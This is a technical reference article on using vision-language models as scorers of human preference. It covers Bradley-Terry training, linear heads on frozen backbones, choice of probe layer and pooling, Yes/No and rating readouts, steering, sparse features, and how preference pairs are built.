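# Vision-language models as scorers of human preference: heads on frozen backbones and GPT-4-class judges

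## Preference scores, vision-language models and the two kinds of scorer

A preference score is a number that estimates how much people would like one output of a generative model compared with other outputs for the same request. When the request or the output contains images, researchers increasingly compute such scores with vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text. For example, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4V(ision) as a Generalist Evaluator for Vision-Language Tasks*, compared human judgments with those of GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, on two generated images for the prompt "digital fantasy painting of a giant tree growing on clouds". The human grades were 100 and 55 out of 100, and GPT-4V's were 100 and 73. In a side-by-side comparison, human and model picked the same image.

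On another prompt, for Edinburgh's monument to Sir Walter Scott, the human grades for the two images were 96 and 88, and GPT-4V's were 91 and 93. These four grades are closer together than the 55 and 73 of the first example, but GPT-4V put the images in the wrong order, and the order is what matters for a preference score.

People's preferences also mix several qualities. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) note in *Human Preference Score v2* that annotators weigh how well an image matches its prompt against how attractive it looks, and that the two can conflict. For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had annotators rate fidelity, harmlessness and alignment with the prompt before ranking the images overall. Each quality is an objective, and a scorer can estimate one objective or a blend.

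### What the scorer looks at

In the tree example the request is text and the output is an image, but the request can also contain an image and the output can be text. Zhang and colleagues include a film still with two captions, and GPT-4V graded it 92 with "The Prince of Egypt" and 55 with "The Prince of China". *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) presents a larger collection of this kind, with 5,211 triplets of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The triplets cover correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and questions about images.

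Some outputs, such as illustrated stories and how-to guides, interleave text and images. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) covers these along with text-to-image generation, image editing, and reasoning problems whose solutions may include sketches, with 1,000 pairs for each task. Unlike plain generation, editing requires the scorer to check that the requested change happened and that the rest of the picture stayed the same.

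A scorer's good result on captions is therefore weak evidence that it can judge generated images. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a small scorer on captions alone, and it did worse than chance at choosing among generated images.

### Inside a vision-language model

Most open VLMs share a layout, shown here with Qwen3-VL, a model family that recurs throughout this literature. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a vision encoder, a network that turns patches of an image into vectors, followed by a projector, which the report calls a "merger". The projector compresses each two-by-two block of vectors into one visual token, whose length matches the vectors that the language model uses for words. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) reports that in the older Qwen2.5-VL, the visual tokens then enter the language model's context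 as word embeddings do. Qwen3-VL also takes features from three levels of the encoder and adds them to the vectors inside the first three layers of the language model.

The language model is a stack of transformer layers. Each layer takes one vector per token and updates it using information from the tokens before it. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. In the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, a hidden state has 2,048 numbers. The 8-billion-parameter version has 36 layers, so a 100-token response produces 3,600 hidden states, not counting those for the image and the prompt.

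After the final layer, the model converts the last token's hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It outputs one token, appends it to the context and runs again for the next.

Each token draws only on what came before it, so token order affects where a score can be read from the hidden states. *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that text has no influence on the visual tokens that precede it. Information about whether the picture matches the prompt therefore has to come from later tokens, and the choice of which tokens and which layer to read matters a good deal.

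### From preferences to scores

Most scorers are built from preference pairs, each consisting of two outputs for the same input, with one marked as preferred. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected its pairs through a web application. A user typed a prompt, saw two images, and chose one or declared a tie. The application then replaced the rejected image, and the user chose again. Pairs can also come from rankings. Xu and colleagues had annotators rank between four and nine images per prompt, and a ranking of nine without ties contains 36 pairs.

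A reward model is a function, usually fitted to such pairs, that assigns a score to an output given its input. The name comes from reinforcement learning, where the score serves as the reward in training a generator. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Write $s(x,A)$ for the score of output $A$ on input $x$. The model assumes that

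$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(s(x,A) - s(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 that people prefer $A$. A lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. To fit the scores, one minimises the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(s(x,y^{+}) - s(x,y^{-})\big)$$

over the pairs, where $y^{+}$ is the preferred output and $y^{-}$ the other. The loss is 0.13 if the preferred output leads by 2 and 2.13 if it trails by 2. Its slope differs as well (0.12 against 0.88), so pairs that the scorer has in the wrong order pull on it roughly seven times as hard. Kirstain and colleagues write their objective with a softmax over two scores, which is the same formula in another notation, and they give ties a target of one half.

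Now add a constant $c$ to every score:

$$\sigma\big((s(x,A)+c) - (s(x,B)+c)\big) = \sigma\big(s(x,A) - s(x,B)\big).$$

Adding a constant to every score changes neither the predicted preferences nor the loss, because the constant cancels when two scores are compared. Paired data therefore cannot determine where zero lies. The constant may even differ from prompt to prompt, since both outputs in a pair share a prompt. For example, one could add 5 to every score for the tree prompt and 50 to every score for the monument prompt. Li and colleagues conclude that a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning across prompts. It is safe to use the scores to pick the best of several images for one prompt, but a rule such as "keep everything above 0.8" needs justification beyond the pairs.

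This is less of a problem for averages when every generator is given the same prompts, because the constant then adds the same amount to each average. Xu and colleagues averaged their scores over 1,000 generated images for each of six generators, and the averages ranked the generators in the same order as human evaluation did.

Multiplying all the scores by a positive number keeps their order but moves the probabilities towards or away from one half. Because each output gets a single score, the model cannot represent circular preferences, where people favour $A$ over $B$, $B$ over $C$ and $C$ over $A$.

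### A head or a judge

A VLM can supply a score in two ways. The first is to attach a head, a small trained function that turns the hidden states of the pretrained VLM, called the backbone, into a number. The simplest head is a weighted sum, and Li and colleagues train just 2,048 weights for one on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. Each output goes through the backbone once, and the model generates no text. Comparing two outputs means comparing their numbers.

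The other way is to use the VLM as a judge, prompting it for a preference or a rating and having it write its verdict in words. Zhang and colleagues distinguish grading each output separately from comparing two outputs directly. The number of direct comparisons grows quickly with the number of candidates, since ten images make 45 pairs, and evaluators commonly run each pair in both orders because models tend to favour an output for its position. Evaluators can use a judge without collecting their own preference data, and can give it new criteria in plain language. The judge can also explain its verdict, though the explanation may not be the real reason for it.

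In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the field's names for the two kinds of scorer: discriminative and generative reward models. They also test a method in between, asking a VLM whether a picture is a good image of the prompt and using the probability of "Yes" as the score. This gives a continuous number without a head.

Access to the model often determines whether researchers use a head or a judge. A head needs the model's hidden states, and companies that sell a model such as GPT-4o through an API generally return text instead. Researchers therefore train heads on open-weight backbones, while the best-known judges are proprietary, so comparisons of the two approaches nearly always compare different underlying models as well.

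### What "frozen" means

Strictly speaking, training leaves every weight of a frozen backbone unchanged and updates only the head. Authors often use the word "frozen" more loosely. Zhou and colleagues say in the same passage that they freeze the vision encoder and language model of their scorer, LLaVA-Reward, and that they train the projector, the head and LoRA adapters on the language model.

A LoRA adapter is a small set of trained low-rank changes to a model's weights. A weight matrix $W$ with 2,048 rows and columns has about 4.2 million numbers. The adapter leaves $W$ unchanged and adds a product $BA$, where $B$ is 2,048 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 2,048, so training adjusts only 32,768 numbers. The language model is frozen in the sense that $W$ does not change, but it computes with $W + BA$, so its hidden states differ from those of the pretrained model. This reference therefore calls such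 a model adapted, and a good score from it does not establish that the pretrained states already held the information.

| Term | What training changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | The head only | Li and colleagues, on Qwen3-VL |
| Adapted | The head and added LoRA weights, sometimes the projector | Zhou and colleagues, on Phi-3.5-vision |
| Partly fine-tuned | The head and some of the backbone's own layers | Xu and colleagues, on BLIP |
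| Fully fine-tuned | The head and the whole backbone | One of the baselines of Su and colleagues |

"Frozen" can also describe a stage in building the backbone itself. The Qwen Team froze the encoder and the language model while it trained the projector of Qwen3-VL, then unfroze everything for the next stage. This is unrelated to how someone later trains a scorer on top of the backbone.

### From CLIP to current judges

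The first widely used scorers of generated images came before the VLM backbones described above and relied on CLIP and BLIP, smaller models that relate images to text. CLIP's image and text encoders map their inputs to vectors in a common space, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how well an image and caption match. People care about more than this match, so researchers trained these models further on human choices. Three such scorers appeared in the spring of 2023.

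ImageReward, an early scorer with a head, uses BLIP to combine image and text features through cross-attention, then passes them to a small network (the head) that outputs one number. Xu and colleagues trained and tested it on 136,892 compared pairs from 8,878 prompts, and they froze part of the backbone because the model otherwise overfitted quickly. PickScore, from Kirstain and colleagues, keeps CLIP's two encoders and uses the inner product of their outputs as the score. Fine-tuning it on more than half a million examples took under an hour on eight A100 processors. Wu and colleagues also started from CLIP to train HPSv2, using the largest of the three collections, which contains 798,090 human choices.

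PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, against 68.0% for human experts, on a measure that gives half credit in some cases involving ties. Its developers called this superhuman, but they acknowledged that the experts were their own friends and colleagues and did not know what the person who typed the prompt had in mind.

This generation of scorers is weak at reading a picture closely. Su and colleagues gave scorers one image and two captions that describe the same things in different arrangements. ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 chose the right caption 54 to 57% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general VLM not fine-tuned on people's choices between generated images, reached 83.4%. That gap is a good reason to build on VLMs, although fine-tuning on such choices can reduce the advantage. Later scorers with VLM backbones include LLaVA-Reward, HPSv3 and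 *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025), which produces a scalar from a 7-billion-parameter VLM.

Researchers began using proprietary models as judges around the same time. In November 2023, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4V as a judge of captions, generated images and edits. A few months later, in *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation*, Wu, Huang and Wei (2024) collected 1.2 million preference choices from GPT-4V and used them to train a scorer with ImageReward's architecture. The two approaches have not been independent since then, because a head trained on a judge's labels may inherit the judge's errors.

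GPT-4o later replaced GPT-4V as the common choice, but is now used mainly as a baseline. In October 2026, Li and colleagues still compared their heads with it on three benchmarks. Hu and colleagues had already found that GPT-4o agreed with human preferences on only 51 to 65% of comparisons, depending on the task, and judged it no longer suitable for evaluating frontier multimodal models. Gemini 3 Pro's agreement was 74 to 80% on the same tasks. Comparisons with GPT-4o help relate one paper's results to another's, but they don't show much about how a scorer would fare against a judge that someone would choose today.

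Those judges are mostly Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5 models. *VisionQ* (2026) compares 21 VLM judges, including GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok-4.20, and finds Gemini 3.1 Pro the most accurate. *KnowVis* (2026) uses a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro as its main judge and repeats the evaluation with Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5. *MDMR-Bench* (2026) uses Gemini 3 Pro by default, with GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Doubao-1.8 as alternatives, and *RubricRM* (2026) includes Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 among its proprietary baselines. *GenOlympiad* (2026) instead uses the older Gemini 2.5 Flash by default, mainly because it is cheap, and checks the results with GPT-5.6 and GPT-4.1.

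## Reading a score from frozen hidden states

Li and colleagues use about the smallest head possible. The image, the prompt and the response go through the frozen Qwen3-VL together, with the response in the place where the model's own answer would stand. At one layer, the probe layer, every token of the response has a hidden state. The head averages these states over the response tokens, a step called mean pooling, and multiplies the average by a vector of trained weights:

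$$s(x,y) = w^{\top}\bar h, \qquad \bar h = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t \in y} h_t^{(N-k)}.$$

Here $x$ is the image and prompt, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $N-k$ is the layer $k$ places below the top. The vector $w$ has one weight for each number in a hidden state, or 2,048 weights for the 2-billion-parameter model. The score has no added constant because it would cancel whenever two scores are compared.

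### The linear head at work

Take an invented model whose hidden states have three numbers. Two responses to the same prompt have the pooled states $(2,1,1)$ and $(1,2,1)$, and the trained weights are $(0.5,-1,1)$. The scores are

$$0.5\cdot 2 - 1\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 1 = 1.0, \qquad 0.5\cdot 1 - 1\cdot 2 + 1\cdot 1 = -0.5.$$

The first response leads by 1.5, so at temperature 1 the Bradley-Terry model gives a probability of $\sigma(1.5) = 0.82$ that people prefer it. Li and colleagues multiply the lead by 0.1 during training, which corresponds to a temperature of 10 and doesn't change the order of the two responses. The same lead then gives a probability of only 0.54, and a probability of 0.82 requires a lead of 15.

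Because the head is linear, one can also score each token first and then average the scores. Suppose the first response has two tokens, with states $(3,1,0)$ and $(1,1,2)$. Their scores are 0.5 and 1.5, which again average to 1.0. Now suppose two 200-token captions differ in a single word, at token 150. Each token's hidden state depends only on that token and those before it, so the first 149 states are identical and cancel when one caption's score is subtracted from the other's. Only the last 51 tokens can make the scores differ, and the average still divides their contribution by 200.

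Averaging also divides out the number of tokens, but length can still affect the score. In heads that Li and colleagues trained on the same kind of data, score correlated with response length at −0.57 on the 2B backbone and +0.44 on the 8B one. The hidden states evidently contain information that correlates with length, and a head can learn to weight it positively or negatively.

With a frozen backbone, the hidden states are fixed and the score is linear in $w$, so the loss is convex and has no poor local minima. Adding a fixed quadratic penalty on the weights ensures that there is exactly one best $w$. Li and colleagues use the AdamW optimiser, which does not minimise exactly this objective, so they tested its settings by training heads with 540 combinations of learning rate, temperature and weight decay. All 540 heads correctly ranked at least 99.5% of pairs like the training pairs, and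 choosing among them changed benchmark accuracy by 0.03 points.

A linear head can find only what lies along a single direction in the hidden states, and that direction may capture little of open-ended preference. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) tests this with human choices between chatbot replies, using Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a frozen text-only model that runs its layers four times per token. A linear head picked the preferred reply 61.5% of the time, and a small nonlinear network 64.9%. Both beat simple rules such as choosing the longer reply, but neither was a strong scorer. A network that saw both replies together did an estimated 0.7 points better than one that scored them separately (confidence interval 0.0 to 1.4), so scoring each reply alone, as the Bradley-Terry model requires, seems to have hurt performance only slightly here.

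### Which layer to read

To choose the probe layer, Li and colleagues stored the hidden states of every layer and briefly trained a linear head on each. They then ranked the layers by accuracy on the five categories of Multimodal RewardBench they call trainable: correctness, general preference, knowledge, mathematics and coding. They left out questions about images, and also the safety category, because their heads' results on safety depended on response length.

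The best layer was never the last:

| Backbone | Layers | Best probe layer | Counted from the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 28 | N-4 | 24 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 36 | N-6 | 30 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 36 | N-12 | 24 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 64 | N-12 | 52 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 40 | N-12 | 28 |

The 4B and 8B models both have 36 layers, but the best layer to read from differs between them, so the number of layers does not determine which one to use. Anyone who changes the backbone has to search again. The search can be coarse, because several adjacent layers perform about as well as the best one.

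In a full training run on the 4B backbone, the head at N-6 scored 63.3% on the trainable categories and a head on the last layer scored 57.5%, a difference of 5.8 points. Li and colleagues call the layer the decisive choice, but they measured this difference on the same categories they had used to pick it. On VL-RewardBench, a separate collection of 1,247 pairs that they did not use to pick the layer, the difference was 2.1 points. On GLM-4.1V-9B, a model from another family, the chosen layer scored 6.4 points higher on Multimodal RewardBench as a whole and 0.4 points higher on VL-RewardBench.

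The smaller gap on VL-RewardBench combines two larger gaps in opposite directions. On the 749 hallucination pairs, where one response describes something that the image doesn't show, the 4B head at N-6 scored 77.4% against 70.0% for the last layer. Subtracting these pairs from the totals leaves 498 pairs on general questions and reasoning, where the last layer led by roughly 60% to 54%. Each layer had only one training run, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But the pattern suggests that the best depth depends on what the scorer has to judge, and that a middle layer is particularly suited to detecting false descriptions.

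A likely reason is that the top layers of a language model prepare to predict the next token, and may discard image details that do not help with that. This is an inference, since the experiments compare accuracy at different depths without examining what each layer holds.

### A head that looks back at the image

LLaVA-Reward, Zhou and colleagues' scorer of generated images, uses a more elaborate head because the visual tokens come before the prompt and so contain no information from it. Zhou and colleagues are also concerned that visual information becomes diluted in the deeper layers, so a head that reads only the last layer may have little of it to use.

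They therefore replaced the usual linear head with a module called SkipCA, short for skip-connection cross-attention. It takes the last-layer hidden state of the token that ends the input, $e_h$, and returns to the visual tokens $e_{v,i}$ as they left the projector, before the language model processed them. In the standard form of cross-attention, the module computes

$$a_i = \operatorname{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{(W_Q e_h)^{\top}(W_K e_{v,i})}{\sqrt d}\right), \qquad r = g\Big(\sum_i a_i\, W_V e_{v,i}\Big).$$

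The first formula compares the end token with every visual token and turns the similarities into weights that add up to one. The second averages the visual tokens with these weights, and a linear layer $g$ turns the result into a score. For a prompt that asks for a purple train, most of the weight could fall on the patches that show the train. The visual tokens contain nothing from the prompt, so the prompt affects only how much each of them counts.

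Zhou and colleagues tested the module by replacing it with a single-layer network and evaluating both versions on MJ-Bench, a benchmark of image pairs sorted by objective. With ties included, SkipCA raised accuracy on safety from 39.7% to 55.2% and on fidelity, meaning freedom from visual defects, from 87.3% to 91.1%. It lowered accuracy on alignment with the prompt from 68.2% to 66.1%. That drop is surprising if the problem is too little interaction between text and image, because alignment depends on that interaction most. The results fit the second concern better, since safety and fidelity can mostly be judged from the picture alone, and SkipCA gives the head renewed access to it. In line with this, the module worked best with visual tokens straight from the projector and clearly worse with tokens from deeper layers.

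A simpler way to let the visual tokens attend to the prompt is to put the prompt first. Li and colleagues do this when the response is an image, with the prompt in the user's turn and the image in the model's turn. Layout matters for text too. When they put the prompt and response together in the user's turn, heads trained on captions lost 2 to 3 points on the reasoning pairs of Multimodal RewardBench 2.

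In LLaVA-Reward, Zhou and colleagues train the projector and LoRA adapters of rank 128, so the hidden states that SkipCA receives change during training to suit SkipCA.

### Last token or average

The best place to read the score differed between the two papers. Zhou and colleagues got their best results from the last layer and the end token. When they averaged the hidden states over all tokens instead, accuracy on the alignment pairs fell from 66.1% to 54.6%, barely above guessing. They compared layers on a different objective, safety, where layer 21 of 32 did fairly well but the last layer did better. Li and colleagues got their best results from a middle layer, averaging over the response tokens. In the one full run where they read the last token instead, accuracy dropped by 7.5 points.

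Neither paper isolates the cause, so what follows is inference. One difference is that the two averages cover different tokens. In LLaVA-Reward, the average includes the image's tokens, which come before the prompt and contain no information about it. An image usually takes up many more tokens than a prompt. In a hypothetical case with 500 visual tokens and 20 text tokens, the text would make up under 4% of the average. Li and colleagues average only over the response, whose tokens all come after both the image and the prompt.

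Training may also matter. LLaVA-Reward's adapters can learn to gather the information the head uses into the end token's last-layer state, because the loss gradient reaches them through that state. A frozen backbone cannot adapt this way, and its last-layer state at the last token was trained to predict the next token. If so, each paper found the best place to read its own kind of model, and neither rule should be applied to the other kind.

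*Learning What Matters* (2026), which describes another vision-language reward model, justifies using the last token with the usual argument that its hidden state gathers information from the whole sequence because it comes after everything else. The last token does have access to all the earlier ones, but this does not guarantee that the model keeps the information a head needs, or keeps it in a form that a linear head can use.

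The last token can still work with a frozen backbone. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small head on the last token of an intermediate layer in Gemma-2-9B, a text-only model, and the head ranked 90 to 95% of pairs correctly on tests of safety and truthfulness. Li and colleagues' own evidence is also mixed. In their brief layer-by-layer comparison, the last token beat averaging at 4B, 8B and 32B, and only the full run reversed the result. They used the same brief comparison to choose their probe layers. The full runs confirm that those layers beat the last layer, but the choice among the middle layers rests on the brief comparison, which was wrong about the pooling rule.

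### Scores from token probabilities

Every VLM comes with a readout of its own, the one it uses to predict the next token. The model multiplies its final hidden state $h$ by a separate weight vector for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the results into probabilities. If one asks whether an image matches a prompt, and considers only the answers "Yes" and "No", then

$$\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})} = \sigma\big((u_{\text{Yes}}-u_{\text{No}})^{\top} h\big),$$

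where $u_{\text{Yes}}$ and $u_{\text{No}}$ are the weight vectors of the two tokens. This is also a linear head. Its weights come from the model's language training instead of from preference pairs, and it has to use the last layer and the last token. A trained head is free to choose the layer, the tokens and the direction, at the price of needing data to choose them with.

VQAScore is the best-known scorer of this type. It uses the probability of "Yes" as a measure of how well an image matches its prompt, although Zhou and colleagues note that its developers fine-tuned the underlying model for this. On the alignment pairs of MJ-Bench, Zhou and colleagues measured 63.2% for VQAScore and 66.1% for LLaVA-Reward. On TIFA 160, another alignment test, VQAScore scored 71.6% and LLaVA-Reward 71.3%. Zhou and colleagues object that such methods learn from labels like "good" and "bad", which makes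 it hard to use pairs of good images where one is slightly better, and that no single answer word suits every objective. The objection about labels applies more to how people have trained these scorers than to the readout itself, since one could fit the difference between the "Yes" and "No" values to preference pairs, as with any other score.

The same idea extends to ratings. *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) takes the model's probability for each possible rating $r_i$ and computes the average:

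$$\hat s = \sum_i r_i\, p(r_i).$$

If the model gives ratings of 0, 0.5 and 1 probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the score is their weighted average, 0.75. A judge that writes out only its most likely rating would return 1. Because the score is continuous, two images that would both be rated 1 by such a judge can get different scores. In this system the model writes out its reasoning before the rating, so scoring is slower than with a single pass. To compare many images, the system picks one as an anchor, assigns it 0.5, and compares each of the others with it. Ten images then need nine comparisons instead of the 45 needed to compare every pair.

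A third readout asks no question at all. The log-likelihood of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities that the model gives to its tokens:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Log-likelihood scoring gives a high score to a response that the model would have been likely to write itself. It needs no training, but it works only for text responses, because these models assign no probabilities to images. Li and colleagues use it as the untrained baseline for their heads, on the same backbones. At 4B, log-likelihood scored 50.7% on the trainable categories, about the same as guessing, and the head scored 63.3%. On VL-RewardBench the figures were 52.5% and 68.0%.

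Log-likelihood did much better when choosing among 16 answers to hard questions about images. With answers from the 8B model, it chose correctly 76.0% of the time, compared with 77.6% for the 2B head and 74.0% for the 8B head. So whether a trained head is worth having depends on the task.

A test with edited captions shows that much of what log-likelihood measures is wording. When an edit introduced an error, log-likelihood and the heads all ranked the original higher at least 93% of the time. When an edit left the caption true, log-likelihood still ranked the original higher 91% of the time. The 2B head did so in 51% of these cases, as a scorer of truth should. The 8B head did so in only 29%, so it also responds to something other than truth.

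### Steering the model with a few examples

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) keeps the "Yes" readout but changes the hidden states used to compute it. The method modifies the outputs of attention heads, which are parallel units within each layer that move information between tokens and are unrelated to the scoring head. It uses up to 130 labelled examples of a criterion. It runs the model on each example, records every attention head's output at the last token, and averages each head's outputs over the examples. A search then selects the attention heads that matter most for the criterion. To score a new response, the method replaces the selected heads' outputs with the stored averages, asks the model whether the response meets the criterion, and takes the probability of "Yes" as the score.

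None of the weights change, so the model is frozen by the strict definition. But as with an adapted model, a good result does not show that the original hidden states already contained the answer.

On Multimodal RewardBench, steering raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 57.2% with the plain "Yes" readout to 69.3%. Most of this gain makes up for the weakness of the plain readout, since the same model reached 66.9% when prompted to choose between the two responses. Steering was much more accurate than that prompt on safety (98.2% against 79.6%) and slightly less accurate on correctness and knowledge. It also raised the safety accuracy of a second model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, from 49.2% to 81.6%, while accuracy in every other category stayed between 48.6% and 54.9%. The paper's explanation is that a few examples can define what counts as safe but cannot cover all of mathematics.

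Steering can also counter a known bias, such as a preference for longer text. In one test, the wrong description of an image was deliberately made longer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the right description 35.2% of the time with the plain readout and 84.3% after steering with 80 examples. However, the examples contained the same bias as the test, so steering may simply have led the model to favor shorter text.

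The paper also presents its method as closing the gap with GPT-4o, but it gives GPT-4o's score on Multimodal RewardBench as 55.4%. Li and colleagues report that the benchmark's developers had published a score of 71.5%. The steered Qwen2.5-VL-7B comes close to that published score but does not pass it.

### Sparse features

A dense hidden state mixes many kinds of information in the same few thousand numbers, which makes it hard to tell what a head has learned to reward. Liu and colleagues try to separate this information with a sparse autoencoder, a network that expresses each hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a much larger set. Researchers can often interpret individual directions, for instance as representing a topic.

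SparseRM keeps the top 128 directions that are active more often in preferred responses than in rejected ones, and the top 128 that are active more often in rejected responses. The inner products of a hidden state with these directions give 256 numbers, which a network with 0.13 million weights turns into a score. The experiments use only text, so it is unclear whether the method carries over to images.

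With Gemma-2-9B, SparseRM ranked 94.4% of safety pairs, 90.2% of red-teaming pairs and 93.6% of truthfulness pairs correctly. The head on the full hidden state, described above, scored 94.7%, 90.3% and 93.6%, so selecting directions did not improve accuracy. Random directions did nearly as well, at 93.0%, 88.0% and 90.7%. Most of the signal seems to be spread so widely through the hidden state that almost any set of directions captures it. This also weakens the claim that SparseRM is interpretable, because a direction's presence in the scorer is poor evidence that preference depends on it.

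Liu and colleagues see SparseRM's benefit in filtering training data that a model has generated itself. The model trained on SparseRM's selection scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher than the one trained on the dense head's. The researchers attribute this to sparse features changing less between human-labelled and model-generated text. The cosine similarity between the two kinds of text was indeed higher in the sparse features, but such a small lead on three datasets is weak evidence of a general advantage.

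## The comparisons that train the head

The probe layer and the pooling rule limit the information available to a head, and the training pairs determine which of that information the head rewards. A preference label records which of two outputs was preferred, but not why. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) makes this point about Bradley-Terry training in general. If the preferred outputs in a dataset also tend to be longer, or to come from a different author, a scorer can fit the labels by rewarding length or authorship. These confounds differ depending on whether the pairs come from human annotators, another model or mechanical edits.

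### Pairs from human annotators

Two answers to the same question usually differ in many ways, and an annotator's choice reflects all of them. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, tested how well a scorer can do without the image, using three datasets of answers to questions about images. In RLHF-V, people corrected a model's answers; in VLFeedback, GPT-4V supplied the preferences; and in POVID, the rejected answers are correct answers with false details added. For each dataset, they trained one scorer with the images and one without, and tested both on held-out pairs from the same dataset.

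| Dataset | Source of the preference | Preferred answer is longer | Accuracy with images | Accuracy without images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V | People | 67.8% | 87.0% | 85.5% |
| VLFeedback | GPT-4V | 59.8% | 87.1% | 85.4% |
| POVID | Added errors | 31.5% | 100.0% | 99.5% |

The images added less than two points on every dataset. Length explains only a little of this, because the text-only scorers did nearly as well on test pairs with balanced lengths. In POVID, the added details often had nothing to do with the question, so a scorer could penalise irrelevant detail without checking whether it was true.

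These shortcuts worked poorly on other datasets. The scorers trained with images averaged 91.4% accuracy on their own datasets but 68.1% on the other two, and the POVID scorer fell below chance on one. Li, Wen and colleagues then gave more weight during training to pairs that a text-only scorer got wrong, which raised the average on other datasets to 78.5%.

When people compare two generated images, both images share a prompt, so a scorer cannot pick the preferred one from the text alone. But it can often do so from general attractiveness. Wu, Huang and Wei tested an aesthetic classifier that never sees the prompt, and it picked the preferred image in 76.8% of the test pairs from HPSv2's dataset, compared with 83.3% for HPSv2. The labels may still be correct, since people may have preferred the more attractive images. However, a scorer can do well on such pairs while learning little about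 whether an image matches its prompt.

### Pairs from another model

A model can replace the human annotators. Wu, Huang and Wei produced 1.2 million comparisons by having GPT-4V rate each image on prompt-following, aesthetics, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranking the images by the average of the four ratings. The resulting scorer predicted human choices in ImageReward's test set with 66.3% accuracy, against 65.1% for ImageReward, which has the same architecture but learned from human rankings. However, ImageReward trained on only about a ninth as many comparisons, so the result does not show that a comparison labeled by GPT-4V is as good as one labeled by a person.

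In *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used open models and tried to remove confounds from the pairs. They had one model write several answers to the same question about an image, changing only the random seed, so that the answers would share a style. A language model then split each answer into factual claims and turned each claim into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the clock reads around 11:20. The preferred answer was the one with fewer claims for which a VLM gave "No" a higher probability than "Yes". Finally, the researchers dropped pairs with a very short preferred answer until the average length difference was under one word.

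Human evaluators judged the preferred answer to be at least as good as the other in 96.7% of these pairs. When the same labelling model gave each answer a single overall rating instead, the figure was 66.7%. Splitting answers into claims therefore made a weak labeller much more reliable. The number of claims is probably still a confound, because an answer that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. Matching lengths on average does not prevent this in individual pairs.

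To test the effect of authorship, Yu and colleagues also replaced the preferred answers with ones written by human annotators and trained a generator on the new pairs. The human answers were better, but the share of the generator's image descriptions that contained invented objects rose from 10.1% to 25.7%. The researchers suspect that superficial differences between human and model writing made the pairs less useful.

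A dataset can also combine human and model labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), language models labeled new pairs using similar pairs with human-verified labels as examples. The project assembled 40 million pairs and kept 26 million for training. The data is text only, so it is unclear how well the method would work with images.

### Pairs made by editing

Constructed pairs need no judge, because whoever makes them knows which response is the original. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) built such pairs by splitting the text of web pages about mathematics into openings and continuations. They treated the true continuation of each opening as the preferred response and continuations from elsewhere in the batch as rejected responses. Training on 11 million tokens raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a text benchmark,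 by up to 7.7 points.

The gain was larger when the rejected continuations were harder to recognise. Cutting only at sentence boundaries filled the batches with unrelated passages, and the best gain was 0.8 points. Cutting anywhere kept many neighbouring passages from the same page in the same batch, so the scorer had to detect finer differences, and this produced the gain of 7.7 points.

Li and colleagues apply the idea to captions from PixMo, a public collection of detailed image descriptions. Most of their rejected responses are same-image perturbations, which are altered copies of the original caption. The smaller of their two training sets has 15,000 pairs in the following proportions:

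| Edit | What it does | Share of pairs | Length relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word substitution | Changes words for colour, number, size or position | 65% | 1.00 |
| Splicing | Replaces the end with the end of another image's caption | 17% | 0.82 |
| Shuffling | Reorders the sentences and drops about 30% of them | 10% | 0.69 |
| Another image's caption | Replaces the whole caption | 8% | 1.10 |

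A substitution might turn a red fence blue. Author, length and style stay the same, and the two captions differ in one fact about the picture. For generated images, the researchers edit the prompt and render both versions with the same random seed, so that the picture for the edited prompt is the worse response to the original prompt. (Another design keeps one image and pairs it with two different prompts.)

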